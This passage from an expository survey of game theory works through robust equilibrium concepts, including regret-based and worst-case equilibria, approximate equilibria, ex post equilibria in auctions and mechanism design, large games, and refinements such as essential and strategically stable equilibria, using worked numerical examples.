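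The inspection game, where the cost of working is between 2 and 4 and the cost of inspecting is between 1 and 3, has a minimax-regret equilibrium in which the employee shirks with probability 9/52 (about 0.17) and the employer inspects with probability 19/52 (about 0.37). The largest regret in this equilibrium is 0.29 for the employee and 0.46 for the employer, compared with 0.6 and 1.2 in the worst-case equilibrium.

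However, a minimax-regret equilibrium need not have the smallest regrets of any profile. In the Left/Right game, it is a minimax-regret equilibrium for both players to toss a fair coin, and each may then have a regret of 1/4. If both choose Left, neither has any regret in either model, but neither player can bring this about alone.

Konczer (2025), in *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty*, reaches the same kind of behaviour by giving each player an imaginary opponent who picks probabilities for the models to maximise the player's expected regret. The player maximises his expected payoff under those probabilities. In the duopoly, the probabilities that support 28 each are 1/2 on a cost of 10 and 1/2 on a cost of 22.

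In Konczer's example, one general attacks through the hills or the valley, and another defends one of the two routes. The attack succeeds if it meets no defence, except that a storm, which nobody can forecast, would destroy an army in the hills. In the only equilibrium of Konczer's kind, the attacker takes the hills with probability 0.59 and the defender guards them with probability 0.29.

Generals who plan for the worst case behave differently. The attacker assumes a storm, so he prefers the valley if there is any chance that the defender is in the hills. In every worst-case equilibrium, the defender therefore guards the valley for certain. The attacker's guaranteed chance of winning is then zero on either route, so the worst-case rule, unlike the regret rule, gives him no reason to prefer the hills, where he would win in calm weather.

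### A bound for small uncertainty

The duopoly has an approximate common equilibrium, and so does any finite game whose uncertainty is small. Suppose that every payoff in every model of U is within d of its value in the nominal model, which we label 0. Expected payoffs are weighted averages of these payoffs, so they are also within d. Let s be a nominal equilibrium. For any model m and any alternative tᵢ,

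uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ; m) ≤ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ; 0) + d ≤ uᵢ(s; 0) + d ≤ uᵢ(s; m) + 2d.

The outer steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because s is a nominal equilibrium. So s is a 2d-equilibrium in every model of U. As with the margin of error for pure equilibria, the factor of 2 is necessary because one payoff can rise while another falls. The same argument applies separately to each action in a mixed strategy, so every action a player uses earns at most 2d less than his best one.

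Conversely, any equilibrium of the true model is a 2d-equilibrium of the nominal one. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, use both bounds for games that analysts can study only through a noisy simulator. If every estimated payoff is within d of the truth, the 2d-equilibria of the estimated game include all the true equilibria, and the rest are 4d-equilibria of the true game. A modeller who computed only the exact equilibria of the estimated game could miss some true ones.

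The bound can be very loose. In the duopoly, take c = 16 as the nominal cost. The cost may be off by 6 and output can be as high as 50, so profits may be off by 300, and the bound guarantees only a 600-equilibrium. But the nominal equilibrium, where each firm produces 28, is a 9-equilibrium. Most of the error in profit is the same for all nearby outputs, so it cancels when a firm compares them. Moving x units away from 28 lowers a firm's profit by x² at the nominal cost, and an error of 6 in the cost can offset this by at most 6|x|. The firm therefore gains at most 6|x| − x², which is never more than 9.

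*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) tightens the bound differently, by weighting each error in an estimated payoff table by how often the players use the strategies concerned. Approximate equilibria are also useful in long-run games. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) looks for approximate equilibria that hold for every way of valuing the outcomes in a given set.

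### Small gains can move behaviour far

The 2d bound limits how much players can gain by switching, but it doesn't show how far they would move. When each firm produces 28 units and c = 10, a firm can raise its profit by at most 9, or about 1%, but to do so it must raise its output by 3 units, or 11%. Regret is the square of the distance to the best reply, so reducing regret by a factor of 100 reduces that distance only by a factor of 10.

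Payoffs can also vary widely across approximate equilibria. If c = 16, both firms producing q is a 9-equilibrium for any q from 26 to 30, and each firm's profit falls from 832 at q = 26 to 720 at q = 30. A modeller who knows only that neither firm can gain more than 9 by changing its output therefore cannot narrow each firm's profit to a range smaller than 112.

Likewise, in the inspection game with a closely measured cost of working, the employee switched between always working and always shirking for a gain of at most 0.01. The bound is reassuring only if people ignore gains that small.

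*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes that an ε-equilibrium may not be close to an exact one. If a player gets 1 from one action and 0.999 from another, choosing the second is a 0.001-equilibrium, but the only exact equilibrium is to choose the first. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) makes the same point for any tolerance, however small.

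In any given finite game, every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact equilibrium if ε is small enough, but the ε required can be extremely small. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) constructs three-player games, whose number of actions is roughly proportional to n, in which a perturbation of size 1/2^(2ⁿ) can create an equilibrium at a distance of order 1/n from every equilibrium of the original game. For n = 10, that perturbation is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. To predict behaviour, a modeller therefore needs a further assumption, such as the one in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010), which considers games whose equilibria stay close together when the payoffs change slightly.

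### When the worst case is not continuous

The existence proof for worst-case players extends to a continuum of outputs if, among other conditions, small changes in outputs have uniformly small effects on payoffs across the models. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017) proved that an equilibrium exists in a broad class of games with continuous actions. Crespi and colleagues later stated the conditions for this result. Each player's set of possible parameters must be closed, bounded and convex, and payoffs must be jointly continuous in the actions and parameters. These conditions ensure that the effects are uniformly small, and the duopoly meets all of them.

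Joint continuity is stronger than continuity in each model, because the minimum of infinitely many continuous functions can be discontinuous. Suppose firm 1 produces an output x between 0 and 1 at a unit cost of 1/2. The price is 1 − my, or zero if that is negative, where y is firm 2's output and m is an unknown positive whole number. Firm 2 loses the square of the difference between the two outputs, so it wants to match firm 1's.

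In every model, x = y = 1/(2m) is an equilibrium, because the price is then 1/2 and firm 1 is indifferent between all outputs. But there is no worst-case equilibrium. If y = 0, the price is 1 in every model, so firm 1 produces 1. If y is even slightly above zero, the price is zero in models with large enough m, so firm 1 produces nothing. Since firm 2 matches firm 1's output, firm 1 wants to change its output in both cases.

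The price falls continuously with y in each model, but there is no limit to how steeply it falls across the models, so the guaranteed price drops from 1 to 0 as soon as y is positive. This cannot happen with finitely many models. It also cannot happen under Crespi and colleagues' conditions, because Berge's maximum theorem then ensures that the worst-case payoff changes continuously. If m could be at most 1,000, for example, firm 1 would always prepare for m = 1,000, and the firms would have a worst-case equilibrium at x = y = 1/2,000.

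The equilibria depend only on the parameters that are worst for some combination of actions, which Crespi and colleagues call the worst-case frontier. Two different uncertainty sets with the same frontier therefore give the same equilibria.

### Identical firms, unequal outputs

In Crespi and colleagues' own duopoly, firm i earns (a − γqⱼ − bqᵢ)qᵢ when it produces qᵢ and its rival produces qⱼ. The firms know their basic margin a, but they don't know γ or b. The coefficient γ is the effect of the rival's output on firm i's price, and b combines the effects of firm i's own output on its price and unit cost. High values of b go with low values of γ.

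For example, let a = 60, let b lie between 1 and 2, and let γ = 5 − 2b. Both firms producing 12 is an equilibrium in every model, so it is both a common equilibrium and a worst-case one. If the nominal model has b = 1.5 and γ = 2, it has no other equilibrium. But there are two more equilibria when the firms are cautious, in which one firm produces 7.5 and the other 15.

What a firm fears depends on its size relative to its rival. Since

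γqⱼ + bqᵢ = 5qⱼ + b(qᵢ − 2qⱼ),

the worst case is b = 1 for a firm that produces less than twice as much as its rival, and b = 2 for one that produces more. The small firm therefore assumes that b = 1 and γ = 3, and its best reply to 15 is 7.5. The large firm would produce more than 15 if it feared only b = 1, and less if it feared only b = 2. It stops at exactly twice its rival's output, where both are equally bad.

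The firms are identical and equally cautious, but one guarantees itself 337.5 and the other 56.25. At 12 each, both would guarantee themselves 144. If the range of b narrows around 1.5 to less than half its width, the unequal equilibria disappear, so a modeller who misjudges the firms' uncertainty may predict a quite different market.

Caution only partly explains the unequal equilibria. In Crespi and colleagues' model they exist only if γ can exceed 2b, which requires unit costs to fall steeply as output grows. A market like that can favour a single producer even without uncertainty. For instance, if the firms knew that b = 1 and γ = 3, there would be an equilibrium in which one produced 30 and the other nothing.

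A follow-up, *Ambiguity aversion as a route to randomness in a duopoly game* (2023), studies firms that plan for the worst case and choose their outputs repeatedly, each expecting its rival to produce the same amount as last time. When the equilibrium is unstable, their outputs can fluctuate chaotically.

### The price of uncertainty

Crespi and colleagues also prove that every worst-case equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the nominal game, where ε is the largest regret any player would have if the nominal model were true. They call a player's regret the opportunity cost of uncertainty, because it is what the player would gain by trusting the nominal model while the others' actions stayed the same. In the example with unequal outputs, it is 9.375 for the small firm and zero for the large one.

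The proof is short, because any profile is an ε-equilibrium if ε is the largest regret of any player. The result is mainly useful as an interpretation of ε-equilibrium. Economists usually say that players might forgo a gain of ε because searching for a better action or changing course is costly. Here they forgo it because they do not trust the nominal model.

Players can have positive regret and still earn more than they would in a game without uncertainty. In the duopoly with a nominal cost of 16, cautious firms produce 26 each and have a regret of 9, but each earns 832, which is 48 more than in the nominal equilibrium. Crespi and colleagues likewise warn that players may be better off under uncertainty.

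When payoffs are linear or concave in the uncertain parameters, the price is at most proportional to the level of uncertainty δ. At δ = 0 the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model, and at δ = 1 it has its full size. In the duopoly with uncertain costs, the paper's general formula gives an upper limit of 300δ. The actual price is 9δ², so halving δ cuts it to a quarter.

Crespi and colleagues also prove a converse, that every ε-equilibrium of a game is a worst-case equilibrium for some uncertainty set around that game. To construct the set, suppose each player loses an unknown amount between 0 and ε if he chooses any action other than his part of the ε-equilibrium. In the worst case he loses ε, which is at least as much as he could gain by switching. They see this as a justification for ε-equilibria in general. But since a suitable uncertainty set can justify any ε-equilibrium, the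 worst-case rule restricts behaviour only if we have independent evidence about what the players consider possible.

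## Auctions in which bidders hold private information

In the duopoly, neither firm knew the cost, but in an auction each bidder usually knows something the others do not, such as what the object is worth to him. A strategy is then a rule, such as "bid half my value", that gives an action for everything a player might know. Strategies of this kind make common equilibria easier to find, because play can vary with the model even though no player knows all of it.

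Let θᵢ be what player i knows, which we call his signal. A model is a list θ of everyone's signals, and U contains every possible list. A strategy σᵢ turns player i's signal into an action σᵢ(θᵢ). The strategies are a common equilibrium, or in the economists' term an ex post equilibrium, if

uᵢ(σᵢ(θᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ); θ) ≥ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ); θ) for every player i, every action a and every list θ.

As before, in a robust equilibrium no player regrets their choice once all the signals are known. Private information does not guarantee that such an equilibrium exists, and it did not help in the inspection game. In an auction, whether one exists depends largely on what the winner pays.

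### Three auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose values are private, meaning that each bidder knows exactly what the object is worth to him and the others' information doesn't affect that value. Each bidder should then bid his value v. If the highest rival bid is b, winning earns him v − b whatever he bid. He therefore wants to win if v is above b and lose if v is below b, and a bid of v achieves both. This is his best bid whatever the others know and however they bid.

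Now suppose that two bidders each have a signal of the object's quality, and each one's value is his own signal plus half the other's, so neither knows his own value. Bidding 1.5 times their signals is still an ex post equilibrium. If bidder 1 wins, he pays bidder 2's bid of 1.5θ₂ for an object worth θ₁ + θ₂/2 to him, so he earns θ₁ − θ₂. He therefore wants to win exactly when his signal is higher, which is when his bid wins.

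For example, if the signals are 10 and 6, the bids are 15 and 9. Bidder 1 wins an object worth 10 + 3 = 13 to him and pays 9. The object is worth 6 + 5 = 11 to bidder 2, who would have to pay 15 to win it, so neither bidder would change his bid.

Bidder 1 bids 15 for an object worth 13 because it would be worth 15 if the other signal were also 10. The two bids would then tie, and a slightly different bid would change the result only in a tie.

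In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, and there is no ex post equilibrium. Suppose values are private again and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. With two bidders, each bidding half his value is an ordinary equilibrium, since that maximises his expected profit. If the values are 10 and 6, the bids are 5 and 3. The winner could have won with a bid just above 3, so his regret is almost 2.

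No other bidding strategies would avoid this. In an ex post equilibrium, the winning bid could never exceed the losing one, because the winner would want to lower it. So both bidders would have to bid the same amount whatever their values. But a bidder who loses with a value above that amount would rather bid slightly more, and a bidder who wins with a value below it would rather lose.

### Why beliefs matter to the seller

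First-price bids also depend on what the bidders believe about each other. If high values are more common, so that a value falls below v with probability (v/20)² instead of v/20, each bidder offers two thirds of his value instead of half. In the two second-price auctions, the equilibrium bids stay the same whatever the bidders believe.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, considered a designer who wants one particular outcome for each list of signals, such as giving the object to whoever values it most. The bidders may believe anything about each other's signals, about each other's beliefs, and so on. They proved that the designer can achieve these outcomes in equilibrium under all such beliefs if and only if he can achieve them in an ex post equilibrium.

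One direction follows from the earlier result that a common equilibrium remains an equilibrium under any probabilities. The other holds because "all beliefs" includes certainty. Bidder 1 might be sure that bidder 2's signal is 6, or sure that it is 7, and his part in the plan must be optimal in each case. Together, these requirements are the ex post condition.

The argument can fail if the designer accepts several outcomes for the same signals. He can then choose different outcomes for bidders with different beliefs, and may succeed under all beliefs without any ex post equilibrium. The equivalence holds if he cares only about who gets the object and can set payments freely, but it sometimes fails if the payments must add up to zero.

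### More bidders, other equilibria and unreliable rivals

The 1.5 rule depends on how strongly each bidder's signal affects the other's value. If each bidder's value is his own signal plus twice the other's, it is an ex post equilibrium for each to bid three times his own signal. With signals of 10 and 6, however, the object is worth 22 to the winner and 26 to the loser. For the object to go to the bidder who values it more, each bidder's signal must affect his own value at least as much as it affects his rival's value. Economists call this the single-crossing condition.

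With three bidders, the second-price auction is too simple. Suppose each bidder's value is his own signal plus half the sum of the others', and the signals are 10, 6 and 4. The first bidder wants to win as long as his signal is above 6. At a signal of exactly 6, the object would be worth 6 + 5 = 11 to him, so 11 is the right price. But this price depends on the third bidder's signal, which the second bidder does not know when he bids. The seller can solve this problem with a generalised Vickrey auction, which asks bidders for their signals instead of bids and charges the winner what the object would be worth to him at the lowest signal with which he would still have won.

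Ex post equilibria need not be unique. In the two-bidder auction, suppose signals cannot exceed 20, so no value exceeds 30. Another ex post equilibrium is for one bidder always to bid 30 and the other always to bid 0, so that the first gets the object free whatever the signals are. Chung and Ely (2019) point out that generalised Vickrey auctions also have other equilibria, most of them inefficient.

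An ex post equilibrium also assumes that the other bidders follow their equilibrium strategies. If bidder 2 has a signal of 6 but bids 14 instead of the equilibrium bid of 9, bidder 1 pays 14 for an object worth 13. *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness* (Feng and Wu, 2026) examines when a seller can make honest reporting a bidder's best strategy whatever the others know and report. The answer depends on how finely the signals divide the possibilities.

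Suppose each of two bidders values an object at his own signal plus half the other's, and each signal can be only 0, 1/2 or 1. The object is then worth between 0 and 1/2 to a bidder with signal 0, between 1/2 and 1 to one with signal 1/2, and between 1 and 3/2 to one with signal 1. These ranges do not overlap except at their endpoints, so the seller can favour bidders with higher signals. If the possible signals are instead 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, neighbouring ranges overlap. A bidder with signal 0 might value the object at 1/2, while one with signal 1/3 might value it at only 1/3. The seller cannot tell these cases apart because the rival's report may be false, so no price is sure to attract a bidder with the higher signal and deter one with the lower. Feng and Wu show that a bidder's chance of winning then cannot depend on his own signal, and the same is true when signals vary continuously.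 An ex post equilibrium avoids this difficulty only because each bidder trusts that the other's bid reflects the other's signal.

### Signals with two parts

Each signal so far has been a single number, but a bidder for a house may know how much he would enjoy living there and also have an estimate of its resale price, which matters to everyone. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved a result about such signals in *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation*. If signals have several dimensions and agents' values depend on each other's signals, then for generic value functions (all but a negligible set), a designer who does not randomise can achieve an ex post equilibrium only by choosing the same alternative whatever the signals are, even if he can use payments.

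The reason is geometric, as an example from a companion note, *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), illustrates. Bidder i's signal is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, pᵢ and cᵢ, and the object is worth pᵢ + cᵢcⱼ to him, where j is the other bidder. The seller must sell to one of the two.

Bidder 1's price can depend on bidder 2's signal but not on his own, because he would otherwise report whichever signal gave him the lowest price. For any given signal of bidder 2, the signals at which bidder 1 is just willing to pay his price form a line in the (p₁, c₁) plane, with winning signals on one side and losing signals on the other. Bidder 2 wins exactly when bidder 1 loses, so bidder 2 must also be just willing to pay his price at every point on this line.

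To move along the line, raise c₁ by a small amount δ and lower p₁ by c₂δ. Bidder 1's value stays the same, but bidder 2's value, p₂ + c₁c₂, rises by c₂δ. His price must therefore also rise by c₂δ. Let P and C be the rates at which bidder 2's price changes with p₁ and c₁. The condition is

C − c₂P = c₂.

P and C cannot depend on bidder 2's own signal, yet the equation must hold for a range of values of c₂. The only solution is C = 0 and P = −1, so bidder 2's price must fall when p₁ rises. If we start on the line and raise p₁ alone, bidder 1 wants to buy because his value has risen, and bidder 2 wants to buy because his price has fallen. The seller has only one object, so the rule is impossible.

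For most value functions, no prices satisfy even the first condition. Jehiel and colleagues express this condition as a requirement that one piece of information substitute for another at the same rate for all agents. When a signal is a single number, the border between winning and losing is a point instead of a line, so no rates have to match. Hashimoto (2008), in *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions*, extends the theorem to agents whose utility need not be smooth or linear in money.

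"Generic" excludes some cases that economists care about. Suppose the object is worth pᵢ + cᵢ + cⱼ to bidder i, so that the parts of the signals add up. The seller can offer it to each bidder i at a price of pⱼ + 2cⱼ. Bidder i then wants to buy exactly when pᵢ + cᵢ is greater than pⱼ + cⱼ, so one bidder accepts and the other declines, except in a tie. This is an ex post equilibrium whose outcome varies with the signals. It is not efficient, because the bidder with the higher p values the object more but may not win it. The theorem also assumes that signals vary continuously. As Feng and Wu note, useful ex post equilibria can exist with multidimensional signals if the possible signals are far enough apart.

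An equilibrium can still be robust in a weaker sense. The companion note shows that in the example with values pᵢ + cᵢcⱼ, the second-price auction has an ordinary equilibrium if all four numbers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each bidder bids the object's expected value to him if the two bids tie. A bidder who then saw the other's bid would not change his own, but he might if he saw the other's signal. The other's bid can come from a high p and a low c or the reverse, and only the other's c affects the first bidder's value.

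### A seller who can keep the object

The proof changes if the seller does not have to sell. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, observes that the impossibility theorem assumes at least two agents care about the choice between any two outcomes. This assumption fails in an ordinary auction, because only bidder 1 cares whether bidder 1 gets the object or nobody does.

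In the same example, let the seller offer the object to bidder i at a price of pⱼ + cⱼ. If bidder 1 accepts, then p₁ + c₁c₂ is greater than p₂ + c₂. Since c₁ and c₂ are at most 1, it follows that

p₂ + c₁c₂ ≤ p₂ + c₂ < p₁ + c₁c₂ ≤ p₁ + c₁,

so bidder 2 declines. At most one bidder ever accepts, and reporting the truth is an ex post equilibrium because no bidder can influence his own price. The earlier contradiction no longer arises, since signals for which the object stays unsold now separate those for which bidder 1 wins from those for which bidder 2 wins. There is no longer a border along which both must be indifferent.

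The drawback is that the seller must sometimes refuse to sell. If the signals are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4), the object is worth 0.7 to bidder 1 and 0.6 to bidder 2, but their prices are 0.8 and 1, so neither buys. If the four numbers in the signals are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the object stays unsold about 39% of the time.

A lower price of pⱼ + cⱼ² reduces this to about 12%, and the two bidders still never both want to buy. But the object goes to the bidder who values it less about 8% of the time. In Bikhchandani's example, the signals are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8). The object is worth 0.66 to bidder 1 and 0.56 to bidder 2, but bidder 1 would have to pay 1.04 and bidder 2 only 0.54, so bidder 2 buys it. Bikhchandani proves that no other ex post mechanism does at least as well as this one for every list of signals and better for some. Among mechanisms that never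 sell to the bidder who values the object less, his first one sells most often.

In their companion note, Jehiel and colleagues accept the point, which considerably narrows the theorem's scope because most auction models that use ex post equilibrium involve private goods. The theorem still applies when an outcome affects several people at once, as when a town decides whether to build a bridge or a firm cares which of its rivals wins a licence.

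### Decisions without money

If the designer cannot use payments, it may be impossible to make the outcome depend on people's signals in an honest ex post equilibrium, even when each signal is a single number. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) gives an example in which two people choose between a safe option, worth 0 to both, and a risky one. The risky option is worth each person's own signal plus half the other's, with signals between −1 and 1. Honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium only if the rule always chooses the safe option or always chooses the risky one.

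To see why, suppose person 1's signal is −0.2. If person 2's signal is 0.3, the risky option is worth −0.05 to person 1 and 0.2 to person 2. If person 2's signal is 0.5, it is worth 0.05 to person 1 and 0.4 to person 2. Person 2 prefers the risky option in both cases, so if the rule chose it in only one of them, he would always report the signal that leads to it. The rule must therefore make the same choice in both cases, even though person 1 prefers the risky option only in the second. Feng and colleagues use steps like this to link all possible pairs of signals.

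The impossibility holds whenever the weight on the other person's signal is strictly between 0 and 1. The rule "choose the risky option if both prefer it" works at 0, where each person's value is private, and at 1, where both people always agree.

Payments can recreate either extreme. Suppose each person pays half the other's signal when the group chooses the risky option, or receives money if that signal is negative. The option is then worth exactly his own signal to him. If each person instead receives half the other's signal, the option is worth the sum of the signals to both, so they agree. Without payments, a lottery can sometimes help. Feng and colleagues construct one that works when there is a third option, worth −1 to both people, that the lottery sometimes selects.

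### Large games

Ordinary equilibria can come close to being ex post when there are many players. Suppose each person can stay at home or go out. Staying at home is worth h to him. Only he knows his h, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Going out is worth 1 minus the share of the others who go out. In equilibrium, each person goes out if his h is below 1/2, so on average half of them do.

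A player whose h is almost exactly 1/2 has the most reason for regret. With 11 players, the share of the other ten players who go out often differs noticeably from a half, and he has a 38% chance of finding that he could have gained more than 0.05 by choosing differently. With 1,001 players, that chance is below 0.1%, because individual differences average out.

Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that players' signals are independent, that no single player has much effect on another's payoff, and that each player's payoff depends on how many others of each type choose each action but not on who they are. The original version also assumes finitely many signals and actions. Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, the probability that someone could gain more than ε by changing action after seeing everybody's signals and actions falls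 exponentially in every equilibrium as the number of players grows.

Players also have almost nothing to gain by departing from their original equilibrium strategies under many changes to the rules, such as letting them move one after another, see some of what others have done, talk beforehand or revise their choices. In their review *Large Games* (2021), Gradwohl and Kalai describe later work that extends the theorem to infinitely many possible signals and actions, and to games in which it matters who the other players are.

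An auction of a single object does not meet Kalai's conditions, because one higher bid can make a rival lose the object. But adding bidders can still reduce regret. If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, the winner of a first-price auction bids on average 3.3 more than necessary with two bidders, and 0.9 more with twenty.

Independence is a more serious restriction. In an example from Gradwohl and Kalai, a television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. On average two thirds of the people know which it is, and they stay at home only if it is good. The rest neither know nor care. They get 1/2 from staying at home and want to go out only if fewer than half of the others do. When the population is large, at least about two thirds of it goes out if the programme is bad, and at most about one third if it is good. The uninformed people therefore choose wrongly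 half the time, and then lose at least about 1/6, however large the population is.

Having many players also doesn't help with uncertainty they all share, such as the unknown cost in the duopoly. If all the firms misjudge that cost in the same way, each firm's regret is the same however many firms there are.

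## Games with arbitrarily small uncertainty

A common equilibrium has to be exactly the same in every model, but an analyst who wants to predict behaviour does not need an exact match. If he has measured the payoffs slightly wrongly, his prediction is still useful as long as the true game has an equilibrium close to the one he computed.

The coin toss in matching pennies passes this weaker test, though it fails the stricter one because only pure equilibria can be common to all models when every payoff is uncertain. Suppose each payoff may be off by up to d, where d is less than 1. Player 2's equilibrium probability of heads is x/(x + y), where x is what player 1 loses by showing heads instead of tails when player 2 shows tails, and y is what he loses by showing tails instead of heads when player 2 shows heads. Both are 2 in the nominal model and between 2 − 2d and 2 + 2d in the others, so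 the probability stays within d/2 of 1/2, as does player 1's. Payoff errors of up to 0.02 therefore move each probability by at most one percentage point.

The weaker test protects an outsider's prediction from small errors in his model. It doesn't help players who are uncertain about the game, because they need to know the true payoffs to find the corresponding equilibrium.

### Small errors in the payoffs

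An equilibrium s of the nominal model is *essential* if, for every δ > 0, there is a d > 0 such that every model with payoffs within d of the nominal ones has an equilibrium within δ of s. (Two profiles are within δ of each other if no action's probability differs by more than δ.) Wu and Jiang introduced this concept for finite games in 1962, and *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* continued their work.

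In almost all finite games, every equilibrium is essential. Two-player games with two actions per player illustrate why. If each player would do strictly worse by deviating from a pure equilibrium, small changes in the payoffs leave that equilibrium in place. The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium are ratios like x/(x + y), where x and y are differences between payoffs, so they change only slightly when the payoffs do.

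The exceptions involve ties. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose Left and 0 otherwise. Both choosing Right is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if player 1 gets even a tiny reward for choosing Left when player 2 chooses Right, Left is always better for him. Player 2 should then choose Left too, so both choosing Right is no longer an equilibrium. The equilibrium where both choose Left is essential, because a player who switches alone loses 1.

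If all payoffs are zero and player 1 has at least two actions, every profile is an equilibrium but none is essential. In any profile, player 1 plays some action with probability 1/2 or less. If we add any positive amount, however small, to all his payoffs from that action, he plays it with certainty in every equilibrium of the new game. The action's probability therefore rises by at least 1/2.

### Small mistakes in play

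Players may also know the payoffs exactly but occasionally choose the wrong action. To model this, Reinhard Selten required players to give every action at least a tiny probability, then let these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Aliprantis and Topolyan (2009), in *Continuity and Equilibrium Stability*, describe an equilibrium as perfect if it is stable against at least one sequence of shrinking mistakes, and strictly perfect if it is stable against every such sequence. Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. Okada (1981) introduced strict perfection, which does not depend on which mistakes are more likely, in *On stability of perfect equilibrium points*.

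The coin toss in matching pennies is strictly perfect. It gives each action a probability of 1/2, so a requirement to play each at least 1% of the time changes nothing. More generally, a small chance of mistakes works like a small payoff error, because it changes the expected payoff of each intended action only slightly. Every essential equilibrium is therefore strictly perfect. The converse is false. When all payoffs are zero, mistakes don't affect payoffs, so every profile is strictly perfect, but none is essential.

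Some games have no strictly perfect equilibrium. In the following one, the column player always prefers First.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player gets 1 from either action if the column player chooses First, so every mixture of Top and Bottom is part of an equilibrium. But each action protects him against a different mistake by the column player. Suppose the column player chooses Second by mistake once in a thousand times and Third twice in a thousand. Top then earns 0.998 on average and Bottom 0.999, so the row player should choose Bottom as often as the rules allow. If Second is the likelier mistake, he should choose Top. No mixture is close to both of these choices, so no single equilibrium of the original game stays close to an equilibrium under all small mistakes.

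This example depends on a tie, which would be a coincidence in a table of arbitrary payoffs. But the tie is unavoidable if the column player moves before the row player, choosing First ends the game, and the row player acts only if the column player chooses something else by mistake, without seeing what it was. Top and Bottom then lead to the same result whenever the column player chooses First, whatever the payoffs from that result. We therefore cannot dismiss such ties as rare in games with successive moves.

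### Robust sets of equilibria

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed looking for a robust set of equilibria instead of a single robust equilibrium. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, a closed set of equilibria is *strategically stable* if every version of the game with small enough mistakes has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property.

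Every finite game has a stable set. The set of all its equilibria has the required property, because as mistakes shrink to zero, the equilibria of the games with mistakes can approach only equilibria of the original game. We can then remove equilibria from this set until removing any more would destroy the property. In the last example, this leaves two equilibria, one with Top and one with Bottom. Whichever mistake is more likely, one of the two is close to an equilibrium of the game with mistakes.

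The remedy makes the prediction less specific. According to van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991), Kohlberg and Mertens accept that a norm of behaviour need not specify what players do in situations that never arise while everyone follows it. This loss seems small in the last example, because both players get 1 either way, but it can be larger, as in a game that Hillas and Kohlberg take from the 1986 paper.

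| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player always prefers Top. The column player then gets 2 either way, and should choose Left if Middle is the more likely mistake and Right if Bottom is. The stable set contains both possibilities, so it doesn't determine whether the row player gets 3 or 2.

Hillas and Kohlberg use this game to show that two reasonable demands on a single solution conflict. The first is that removing an action a player would never choose should not change the solution. The second is that no player should choose an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse. If we remove Bottom, the second demand requires Left, but if we remove Middle, it requires Right.

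They conclude that insisting on a single solution is a mistake. In their view, a mixed strategy describes what others expect a player to do, and often nobody needs a precise expectation. A stable set can still limit those expectations. In one of their examples, player 1 can stop the game, which gives both players 3, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can then end the game, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 1, or return the move to player 1, who chooses between 0 each and 2 each. In the stable set, player 1 stops, and player 2 would end the game with a probability of at most 1/2 if given the move. If the probability were higher, player 1 would prefer to pass.

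Hillas and Kohlberg admit that their interpretation has problems with more than two players. A third person who has to bet on whether the row player chooses Top or Bottom in the insurance example does need a precise expectation, and the stable set does not supply one. They also want a solution to be connected, so that it represents one pattern of behaviour. Connectedness would add every mixture of Top and Bottom to the set and leave the row player's strategy completely undetermined. Kohlberg and Mertens regarded their definition of stability as a first attempt, and Mertens later reformulated it.

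### Small doubts about what others know

Players may also be almost sure of the payoffs but less sure of what others know. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, consider games in which, with probability 1 − ε, the payoffs are the nominal ones and every player knows his own payoffs. With probability ε, the payoffs may be completely different. They call an equilibrium of the nominal game robust if every such game with small enough ε has an equilibrium in which the players' average behaviour is close to it.

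In the Left/Right game, where players get 2 each for meeting at Left and 1 each for meeting at Right, both choosing Right survives small payoff errors and small mistakes, but not the following kind of doubt about the game. Suppose chance draws a whole number n ≥ 0 with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Player 1 learns only which of the sets {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … contains n, and player 2 learns only which of {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains it. The payoffs are the nominal ones, except that when n = 0 player 2 prefers Left whatever player 1 does.

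If player 1 learns that n is 0 or 1, he considers 0 slightly more likely, so he expects player 2 to choose Left with a probability above 1/2. A probability of 1/3 would be enough to make Left his best reply. If player 2 learns that n is 1 or 2, he considers 1 more likely. Player 1 chooses Left when n is 1, so player 2 should too. The same argument applies to each later n in turn, so nobody ever chooses Right, however small ε is. When n is 1,000, both players know the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on through hundreds of steps, but they still choose Left.

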